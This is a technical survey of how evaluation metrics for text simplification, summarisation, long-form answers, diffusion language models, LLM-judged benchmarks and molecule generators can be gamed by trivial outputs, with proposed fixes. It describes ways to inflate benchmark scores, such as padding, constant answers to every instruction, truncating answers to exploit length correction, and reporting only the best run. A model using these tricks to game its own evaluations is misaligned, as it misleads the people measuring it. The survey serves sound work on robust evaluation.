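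Having eight references makes the problem worse. Their writers mostly replaced difficult words and did not split sentences, so much of each source survives in at least one reference. If each writer independently had a 50% chance of keeping a particular four-word run, the chance that at least one of the eight kept it would be $1 - (1/2)^8$, or 99.6%. *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) reports BLEU scores for copies of 99.4 on one widely used test set and 92.8 on another.

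Sulem and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings of simplicity. Across seven systems that did not split sentences, one of which just returned its input, the correlation was −0.59 with eight references and −0.81 with one. Seven systems are few, but BLEU plausibly rewards closeness to the source, since its correlation with that closeness was more than 0.8. iBLEU subtracts some overlap with the source, but with eight references its correlations with the human ratings were identical to those of BLEU, so the subtraction apparently left the ranking unchanged. Using the human splits as references didn't help either, as BLEU's correlation with simplicity was −0.70 across six systems that specialise in splitting.

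#### SARI

The main repair is SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016. It compares the output with both the source and the references, and scores three operations separately: adding, keeping and deleting words. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) computes an F1 score for each operation, as other papers that use the same software do. F1 combines precision $P$ (how many of the system's operations the reference also made) with recall $R$ (how many of the reference's operations the system made):

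$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \qquad\qquad \text{SARI} = \frac{F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + F_{\text{delete}}}{3}$$

SARI does this for runs of one to four words, but single words are enough to show how it works. If the source is *He purchased a residence near Boston* and the reference is *He bought a house near Boston*, the reference keeps four words, deletes *purchased* and *residence*, and adds *bought* and *house*.

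A copy keeps all six words of the source. Four of those are correct, so for keeping words, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/4 and F1 is 0.80. The copy adds and deletes nothing, so its recall is zero for both additions and deletions. The table compares it with two other outputs.

| Output | Keep | Add | Delete | SARI (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *He purchased a residence near Boston* (copy) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
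| *He bought a residence near Boston* | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| *Boston* | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A copy scores at most 1/3 when the reference both adds and deletes words, so SARI fixes BLEU's failure. But the single word *Boston* scores higher than the copy. It omits five of the six words, and it gains more from deleting the two that the reference also deleted than it loses from dropping the three it should have kept. Few systems would produce such an output, but the example shows that SARI can score a damaging change above no change.

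Human ratings suggest a similar weakness among real systems. When Sulem and colleagues tested systems that did not split sentences, SARI correlated at 0.52 with ratings of simplicity but at −0.86 with ratings of meaning preservation. The systems that changed the most were likely to make more simplifications and more mistakes. SARI also did not correlate with ratings of simpler sentence structure, perhaps because the references only replaced words. SARI does not reward splitting a sentence if no reference does so.

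#### Readability formulas

Many papers on simplification also report the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs. The formula is

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

and lower values mean easier text. A sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables gets $7.8 + 17.7 - 15.59 = 9.9$. If a system puts a full stop after every fifth word, the average sentence length falls to 5 and the grade falls to 4.1. The text has become almost six school years easier by this measure, although every word is the same and the pieces may no longer be grammatical.

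The formula is easy to game because, as *Text Simplification by Tagging* notes, it uses neither the source nor the references. A system could also answer every input with *The cat sat*, which has three words and three syllables and gets a grade of −2.6. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, argue against using the formula to evaluate simplification. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) cites their work when it advises caution with readability formulas, but notes that simplification evaluations still often use this one.

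On the outputs of ordinary systems, the grade level is more informative than these examples suggest. In tests by Sulem and colleagues, it followed human ratings of simplicity somewhat better than SARI did, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.52 for SARI. When they added the human splits to the comparison, the correlations fell to 0.51 for the grade level and 0.26 for SARI. People who split a sentence to make it clearer also lower its grade level, so clearer text usually has a lower grade level, but a system can lower the grade level without making the text clearer.

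#### How recent papers score simplification

*Translate or Simplify First* (2026) describes SARI as widely used and notes that surveys of the field recommend combining several measures because none captures the whole task. In practice, this often means reporting several scores side by side. For example, *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) used SARI, BLEU, BERTScore and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the 2025 SimpleText shared task, in which teams simplified scientific writing.

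These four scores protect fairly well against the trivial outputs above. A plain copy would do well on BLEU and BERTScore but have a low SARI and an unchanged grade level. A copy with extra full stops is harder to catch, because it would probably still do well on BERTScore and reasonably well on BLEU, and its grade level would look excellent. Only SARI is likely to expose it, because the output adds and deletes almost nothing apart from punctuation. An author who wanted to make a system look good could still emphasise the other three scores.

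Some researchers now prefer metrics learned from data. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) reports LENS, which is computed from the source, the output and the references, and BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings of fluency and meaning. The paper also uses a classifier that predicts the level of language skill a text requires. It includes SARI mainly for comparison with earlier work.

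### Summaries and long answers with extra words

ROUGE, the standard overlap score for summaries, has the opposite problem to n-gram precision. In its original form, it is a recall score. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) gives the formula for runs of $n$ words as

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}}$$

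where $g$ goes through the different runs in the reference. The length of the output doesn't appear in the denominator, so adding words at the end can raise the score but never lower it. The trivial output is therefore the whole source document.

Suppose a reference summary has 50 words and 45 of them occur in the 500-word article. Returning the whole article as the summary gives a recall of 45/50, or 0.90. A careful 50-word summary that shares 25 words with the reference gets 0.50.

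A common fix is to report F1 instead. The article's precision is 45/500, or 0.09, so its F1 is 0.16, while the good summary still has 0.50. Not all papers report F1, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* also describes the two-word version of ROUGE as recall. Readers need to know whether a paper used recall or F1 before comparing systems whose outputs differ in length.

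Padding can still raise F1. If an output of $o$ words shares $m$ of them with a reference of $r$ words, F1 simplifies to $2m/(o + r)$. Adding a word raises this on average if its chance of matching is greater than $m/(o + r)$, which is half the current F1. This threshold is 25% for a system with an F1 of 0.50 but only 10% for one with an F1 of 0.20, and in a long text common words such as *the* and *is* can easily exceed 10%. Padding therefore helps most when scores are low, until the output has used up the common words in the reference.

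Scores are low in long-form question answering, where a system writes a paragraph in reply to an open question. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied this task on ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The standard score for ELI5 was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the system's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed.

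In one study of question answering, two trivial outputs could score higher on ROUGE-L than RAG, a serious system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them. One output repeated the question over and over, and the other was a random answer from the training data. RAG scored only 14.1. The researchers' own system scored 23.2, and it and its close variants had the highest scores on the public leaderboard. It also scored higher than answers written by people, but human judges preferred the human answers 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

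In an example about shielding electronics, the human answer scored 18.6 on ROUGE-L, an unrelated answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, and a long, repetitive answer from the system scored 24.8. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer attribute the metric's weakness to the number of acceptable answers, which is much larger than in translation or summarisation. Two good answers to the same question may share little except ordinary English words, which also appear in answers to other questions.

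The leaderboard, part of a benchmark called KILT, already had a safeguard. Its main score equals the answer's ROUGE-L if human annotators had marked the system's top retrieved document as relevant, and 0 otherwise. Repeating the question without retrieving anything therefore scores 0. But the formula doesn't check whether the system used the document, so a system could retrieve the right page, ignore it, and still get the ROUGE-L score for repeating the question.

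The researchers' own system came close to this. It found the right document for 10.7% of the questions, and 10.7% of its ROUGE-L of 23.2 is 2.5, almost the same as its official combined score of 2.4. This is roughly the score to expect if finding the right document made no difference to the answer. To test this, they replaced the retrieved documents with random passages from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2 on the data they used for this test. Human judges preferred the answers based on the real documents 40% of the time and those based on random passages 33% of the time, with the rest ties. At another setting of the system, they preferred the answers based on random passages slightly more often.

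The dataset partly explains this. At least 81% of the validation questions also occurred in the training data in different words, so a system could learn a suitable answer in advance. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer recommend that researchers always report how a system scores when random documents replace the ones it retrieved. The score should drop sharply if the system's answers depend on what it retrieves.

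## Trivial outputs when there is no input to copy

In open-ended generation, a system has no source text to copy. Often there is also no reference text to compare the output with, so another model scores it, either by measuring how predictable the text is or by picking the better of two texts. The trivial output is then a text that happens to score well with that model, and a system can produce the same one every time.

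### Generative perplexity

Most language models write one token at a time. Evaluators can test such a model by measuring its perplexity on real texts it hasn't seen, which is called validation perplexity. A model that handles only some kinds of text has high perplexity on the rest.

Diffusion language models start from a fully corrupted text and revise many positions at once over a series of steps. The same text can result from so many different series of steps that adding up their probabilities is impractical. Researchers therefore have the model write texts and measure their generative perplexity, which is their perplexity under a second model, the scorer, usually GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, call this measure the de facto standard for these models and show that it has a serious flaw.

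Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes the text $x$, and $R(x)$ the probability that the scorer assigns to it. For texts of $L$ tokens, generative perplexity is $\exp(H_\times/L)$, where $H_\times$ is the cross-entropy:

$$H_\times(G,R) = -\sum_x G(x)\log R(x)$$

Since $\log R(x) = \log G(x) - \log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$, the sum splits into two parts:

$$H_\times(G,R) = \underbrace{-\sum_x G(x)\log G(x)}_{H(G)} + \underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}}_{KL(G\|R)}$$

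$H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its texts are and equals 0 if it always writes the same one. $KL(G\|R)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals 0 if the generator writes each text as often as the scorer would. A generator can lower their sum by becoming more like the scorer or by writing less varied texts, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Validation perplexity splits in a similar way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the real texts, so it is the same for every model under test.

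A generator can get the best possible score with no variety at all, by always writing the text with the highest probability under the scorer. The cross-entropy is the average of $-\log R(x)$ over the generator's texts, so it can't be lower than the smallest value of $-\log R(x)$, which is the value for that text.

Suppose only three texts are possible, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a divergence of 0, for a total of 1.5. A generator that always writes the first text has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, for a total of 1, which is the better score because lower is better.

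### Four generators that need no training

Franca and Tong built four generators from nothing more than counts of common tokens and phrases:

- **Top-k IID** draws every token independently from the $k$ most common ones, according to their frequency.
- **Mirror-k** writes the first half of a text in the same way and then repeats it.
- **Periodic-k** lists the $k$ most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end. Its text begins with a comma, *the*, a full stop, *to*, *of* and *and*, and is the same every time.
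- **Phrase bank-m** joins random five-token phrases from the $m$ most common ones.

The table compares them with some trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Unigram entropy measures how varied the tokens are within each text, averaged over all the texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU between pairs of texts from the same generator, and equals 1 when all the texts are identical. MAUVE, explained below, ranges from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

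| Generator | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (trained) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
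| MDLM (trained) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |

Periodic-400 beat Plaid, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on both perplexity and unigram entropy. On LM1B, a dataset of shorter texts, Periodic-64 reached a perplexity of 29.4, while real text scored 56.9 and the best trained model 72.1.

Repetition probably explains most of this. The scorer predicts each token from everything before it, so after one pass through the list it can predict the later passes. With a shorter list, more of the text is repetition. On OpenWebText, the Periodic generators whose unigram entropy fell within the range of the trained models had perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, far below the perplexity of real text.

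### Adding a score for variety

Researchers already knew that repetitive text could have a low generative perplexity. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that excluding more of the improbable tokens during sampling produced repetitive texts with suspiciously low scores. For this reason, papers such as *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) agrees that this catches the extreme failures.

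Unigram entropy can identify some of the four generators. Top-64 IID and Phrase bank-5000 have lower unigram entropy than any trained model in the comparison, the lowest of which scored 5.18. But unigram entropy only measures variety within a text. A text that uses 400 tokens about equally often has an entropy close to $\ln 400 \approx 5.99$, even if the generator produces that same text every time. Periodic-400 therefore has a higher unigram entropy than real text, although its $H(G)$ is zero. An evaluator could reject values above that of real text, but Periodic generators with shorter lists would still pass.

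Subtracting $H(G)$ itself would remove the reward for low variety, but nobody can estimate $H(G)$ from a sample of realistic size. In a sample of 1,024 long texts from a typical model, virtually every text is different, so the simplest estimate is about $\log 1{,}024$ whether the model can write thousands of texts or billions.

Position-wise entropy is easier to compute. It measures how much the token at each position varies from text to text, then averages the results across positions. It is zero for Periodic, so it detects that generator. It doesn't detect Mirror, because each token in the second half varies from text to text as much as the one it repeats. When Franca and Tong divided generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy, Mirror scored better than every trained diffusion model.

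### Comparing whole collections of text

Distributional measures compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. One such measure, MAUVE, turns each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and compares how real and generated texts are spread over them. If a generator repeats one text, all its outputs land in one cluster, while real texts are spread over many. On OpenWebText, all four untrained generators had MAUVE scores of 0.010 or less, while the worst trained model scored 0.307.

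Franca and Tong also propose a measure based on compression. They fit one compression model to real texts and another to generated texts, then count the extra bits each needs to encode the other kind. For the trained model ELF-M, encoding real text with the compression model fitted to ELF-M's output took 0.181 extra bits per byte, while encoding ELF-M's output with the one fitted to real text took only 0.050. ELF-M's texts look realistic over short stretches but cover too little of the variety in real text. For Periodic-400, the figure for encoding real text was 5.94, compared with at most 0.48 for any trained model. The compression models use at most the previous two and a half bytes, so the measure can't show whether a text makes sense as a whole.

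Other distributional measures were less reliable. A measure that compares short runs of characters ranked Mirror above two trained models on OpenWebText. MAUVE gave one trained model 0.007 on LM1B, barely above the untrained generators' 0.004. The rankings also depend on how the measure turns texts into vectors, and changing that method moved ELF-M from second to ninth. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting several distributional measures that represent text differently.

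Generative perplexity is more useful when nobody is trying to exploit it. Its ranking of the 12 trained generators on OpenWebText had a correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of a large language model judge. But an ordinary model can also move towards the same flaw. When CoBit-M took more sampling steps, its perplexity fell, but its texts became more alike and moved further from real text on another distributional measure.

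The judge ranked all four untrained generators below every trained one because their texts are incoherent. It compared only two texts at a time, so it would not have detected a generator that wrote the same excellent text every time. More generally, if a score is an average over separate texts, a generator can maximise it by always writing the best-scoring text.

### Long answers in benchmarks with model judges

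Chatbot benchmarks give the system an instruction to answer, so copying the input is of little use. In AlpacaEval, a language model judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the system's answer.

Longer answers win more often. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its standard win rate is 50% by definition. The table shows win rates in percent before and after a correction for length.

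| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

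$$p(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is recomputed.

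Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.76 and the instruction term is 0. The predicted win rate is $\text{logistic}(0.36)$, or 59%. Removing the length term lowers it to $\text{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40%, so a model that seemed better than the baseline turns out to be worse.

The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models dropped eight places, possibly because their developers had tuned them towards long answers.

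The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. Claude 2.1 gains five points when asked for detail, though some of that may be deserved if the detailed answers are more useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

The correction also created a new way to game the score. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to shortness and predict that full-length answers would have won. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's outputs. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

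Length control also doesn't prevent an answer that ignores the instruction from scoring well. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that giving the same answer to every instruction could achieve a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Judged benchmarks in 2026

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlpacaEval is still in use, along with MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It warns that older results may become impossible to reproduce because OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several of these benchmarks used as a judge. The paper's software lets evaluators substitute other judges, including open models that a company can't withdraw.

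Recent studies disagree about how much length still affects judges' verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

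All three of those models were also among the 21 judges, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different texts, prompts and measures. A developer gaming a benchmark would lengthen an answer without improving it, and Soumik's pairs are closer to that.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. Their bias scores ranged from +0.40 to +0.76, while two people who rated a sample of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time. A regression can correct for formatting as it can for length, and Arena-Hard's current official setup includes such a style control.

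A developer can also gain from chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran Arena-Hard three times with the same answers, judge and instructions. On average, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between two runs, while the total score moved by only about one point out of 100. That change in score was enough to move the tested model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th among 28 models. A developer who reported only the best run would gain four places without changing the model.

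### Molecules one atom away from the training data

Chemists use similar generators to propose new molecules, often written as text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, for example, is *CCO*. The *GuacaMol* (2018) benchmark gives a generator five scores between 0 and 1:

- **Validity** is the share of outputs that are valid molecules.
- **Uniqueness** is the share that are not duplicates.
- **Novelty** is the share that do not occur in the training data.
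- **KL divergence** measures how closely their physical and chemical properties match those of the training molecules.
- **Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD)** does the same for features computed by a neural network.

A generator that returns training molecules does well on all of these except novelty. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, by Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), describes a generator called AddCarbon that avoids this problem. It picks a training molecule, inserts one carbon atom at a random position in the molecule's text form, and keeps the result if it is valid and new. For example, ethanol (*CCO*) could become propanol (*CCCO*). The scores below are from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, which summarizes the work, and the last column is their plain average.

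| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | KL | FCD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training molecules | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.785 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 | 0.955 |
| Neural network (VAE) | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.938 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 | 0.970 |

AddCarbon has the highest average, although it has learned nothing about chemistry. It scores well because the novelty score counts a molecule as entirely new even if it differs from a training molecule by only one atom.

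The FCD score also makes AddCarbon look closer to the LSTM than it is. *SmileyLlama* notes that the score is $\exp(-0.2 \times \text{FCD})$, which compresses the underlying distances. Inverting the formula gives a distance of 0.69 for AddCarbon and 0.46 for the LSTM. AddCarbon's distance is about 50% larger, but the scores differ by only 0.042.

Later work has made novelty harder to fake. *Prospective de novo drug design with deep interactome learning* replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance to the most similar training molecule. The distance is 1 minus the share of structural features the two have in common, so a molecule that shares 45 of 50 features gets only 0.1. *MolHIT* (2026) counts new scaffolds, where a scaffold is what remains of a molecule after its side chains are removed. An extra carbon in a side chain leaves the scaffold unchanged, but one in a ring enlarges the ring and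 creates a new scaffold, so AddCarbon would still get some credit. *MolHIT* also counts how many scaffolds from unseen test molecules a generator produces, which is harder to achieve with random edits.

*Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) removes exact copies of training molecules before computing the other scores. Removing them reversed one of its comparisons between generators on a dataset of natural products, so copies can matter even in ordinary evaluations. The filter wouldn't affect AddCarbon, because none of its molecules is an exact copy. Near-copies are also a problem for crystalline materials. *Transport Novelty Distance* (2025) proposes a measure that combines quality and novelty, but reports that the measure may not fully detect a model that memorises its training data without reproducing it exactly.

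Renz and colleagues recommended measuring the probability that a generator assigns to unseen test molecules, which is the same idea as validation perplexity. AddCarbon would do very badly because it can only produce molecules that are one carbon away from a training molecule. But this test works only for generators whose probabilities researchers can compute, and that limitation led to generative perplexity.

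Only some papers have changed how they use validity, uniqueness and novelty. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites AddCarbon and treats novelty and uniqueness only as sanity checks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026) still compares models by all three metrics, and many of the values are at or near 100%. AddCarbon reached at least 99.9% on all three, so these values can't show that a model does more than make small edits to its training data.

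## Choosing a formula to combine the scores

Reporting style accuracy, content preservation and fluency side by side exposes most trivial outputs, but it doesn't show which of two real systems is better when one leads on style and the other on content. People who rank systems, or choose which saved version of a model to keep, need a single number, so they use a fixed formula to compute a combined score from the separate ones. The choice of formula matters because a trivial output usually scores perfectly on one property and fails on another, and some formulas let the perfect score make up for the failure.

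### Five common formulas

Suppose an output has a style score $a$ and a content score $b$, both between 0 and 1. The table shows the combined scores from five formulas for a copy of the source ($a = 0.02$, $b = 1$) and a mediocre rewrite ($a = b = 0.5$).

| Formula | Definition | Copy | Mediocre rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $(a+b)/2$ | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{ab}$ | 0.14 | 0.50 |
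| Harmonic mean | $2ab/(a+b)$ | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Product | $ab$ | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the copy above the rewrite, while the other four formulas rank it far below and give zero whenever either score is zero. The geometric mean of $n$ scores is the $n$-th root of their product, and the harmonic mean is $n$ divided by the sum of their reciprocals. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

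The formulas differ in how much content it takes to offset a small loss of style. Under the arithmetic mean, one point of content always offsets one point of style. With a style score of $a$ and a content score of $b$, it takes about $b/a$ points of content under the geometric mean and $(b/a)^2$ under the harmonic mean. If a system scores 0.3 on style and 0.9 on content, that is about three points under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no amount of content can offset this system's loss of style.

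The harmonic mean of two scores is also never more than twice the lower score. A copy with a style score of 0.02 therefore can't get more than 0.04, however well it preserves the content.

For two scores, the product ranks outputs in the same order as the geometric mean, since the product is the geometric mean squared. But the product shrinks as the number of scores grows. Four scores of 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9 and a product of 0.66, so products of different numbers of scores aren't comparable. Some researchers choose the product because it penalises low scores severely. *Taming I2V models for Image HOI Editing* (2026) multiplies a score for keeping a person or object recognisable by a score for visual quality, so that an output with poor realism gets a low combined score even if the person or object is recognisable. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.27, where an arithmetic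 mean would give 0.60.

The minimum is strict in a different way because it ignores every score except the lowest. If style accuracy stays at 0.5, raising content preservation from 0.5 to 1.0 doesn't change the combined score.

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines countries' scores for health, education and income. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a high score in one dimension now compensates less for a low score in another. For example, a country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean (0.70) as a country that scores 0.7 on all three, but its geometric mean is only 0.62. UNDP also revised the data and the scales that year, but according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the new mean did most to change the trade-offs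 between dimensions.

UNDP kept the arithmetic mean within the education dimension, which combines adults' years of schooling with the years children can expect. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) defend letting one of these make up for the other. The same reasoning can guide an evaluator of text. Two measures of the same property, such as two content scores, can reasonably make up for each other, but style and content can't, because a perfect copy in the wrong style is not a partial success at changing the style.

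### Paper titles and news titles

An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much the formula matters for real systems. They collected about 108,000 titles of scientific papers and as many science and technology news titles, and trained systems to turn one kind into the other without matched pairs. The autoencoder learns only to reproduce its input. The multi-decoder system has a separate text generator for each style, and the style-embedding system has one generator that receives a vector representing the style.

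Each system has several versions of different sizes. The table uses the autoencoder version with the highest content preservation and, for each of the other two systems, the version with the highest style accuracy. Fu and colleagues published only the style and content scores, and the table's other numbers are calculated from those scores.

| System | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Product | Minimum |
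|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.0135 | 0.9837 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Style-embedding | 0.596 | 0.8957 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Multi-decoder | 0.9915 | 0.8335 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

All five formulas rank the systems in the same order, but they differ in how far behind they place the autoencoder, which almost always returns its input. Its arithmetic mean is two thirds of the style-embedding system's, which makes it look only somewhat weaker, but its harmonic mean is less than 4% of the style-embedding system's.

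That result depends on a good style classifier. Fu and colleagues' title classifier labelled 98.8% of real titles correctly, so a perfect copy should have a style accuracy of about 0.012, close to the autoencoder's 0.0135. On Amazon reviews, which they also tested, the sentiment classifier was right only 84.8% of the time. A perfect copy would have a style accuracy of about 0.15 and a harmonic mean of 0.26, roughly ten times the autoencoder's score on titles, even though the system would still only be copying its input.

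There is also reason to doubt the multi-decoder's 0.91. In one published example, it turned the news title *luxury fashion takes on fitness technology* into *foreign banking carbon on fitness technology*. Such a system can score well partly because the combined score doesn't measure fluency. But the new title has also lost most of the original's meaning, which a content score of 0.83 doesn't reflect.

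### Unrelated titles with a high content score

Fu and colleagues tested their content score on unrelated sentences. They drew 2,000 random sentence pairs from each dataset and found an average similarity of 0.609 for titles and 0.863 for reviews. A score's floor is the value it gives to an unrelated output, and these floors are far above zero.

This is probably because minimums and maximums over the words make up two thirds of each sentence vector. The minimums tend to be negative and the maximums positive in any sentence, so even unrelated sentences have vectors that point in broadly similar directions.

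A high floor allows gaming that none of the five formulas prevents. A system that ignored its source and returned a random real title in the target style would score about 0.988 on style accuracy, the rate at which the classifier recognises real titles, and about 0.609 on content preservation. The table compares this system with the style-embedding system.

| Output | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Product | Minimum |
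|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real title | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Style-embedding | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The random title wins every time, and it would do well on fluency too because a person wrote it.

The figure of 0.609 may be too high, because Fu and colleagues don't specify whether the two titles in a random pair came from different styles. A paper title and a news title probably have less in common than two news titles do, so if the sample included same-style pairs, the correct floor for this comparison would be lower. The random title has a higher harmonic mean than the style-embedding system as long as the floor is above 0.56. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by pairing each source with a random sentence in the target style.

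The repair is to subtract the floor and stretch what remains back to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$b' = \max\left(0,\ \frac{b - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}\right)$$

UNDP does the same before taking its geometric mean. It subtracts a minimum from each country's value and divides by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years, which UNDP considers the least that a society needs to survive over time.

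With a floor of 0.609, the style-embedding system's content preservation of 0.8957 becomes 0.287/0.391, or 0.73. The table shows how the combined scores change.

| Output | Rescaled content | Harmonic, before | Harmonic, after | Arithmetic, after | Minimum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real title | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Style-embedding | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
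| Multi-decoder | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

After rescaling, the harmonic mean gives both trivial outputs a score at or near zero, while the arithmetic mean still gives each about half marks. Scoring trivial outputs this low requires both a formula that heavily penalizes a low score and a scale on which an unrelated output gets one.

Rescaling also changes the comparison between the two real systems. The multi-decoder's lead on the harmonic mean shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07, and the style-embedding system moves ahead on the minimum. Before rescaling, every formula gave the same order, so an evaluator could have concluded that the choice of formula didn't matter much.

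A trivial system could still score well by searching a large collection for the real title most similar to the source, instead of picking a title at random. To match the style-embedding system's rescaled harmonic mean, the retrieved titles would need an average similarity of about 0.80 to their sources, compared with 0.56 before rescaling. Whether a search could reach 0.80 depends on the collection, so this baseline is worth running.

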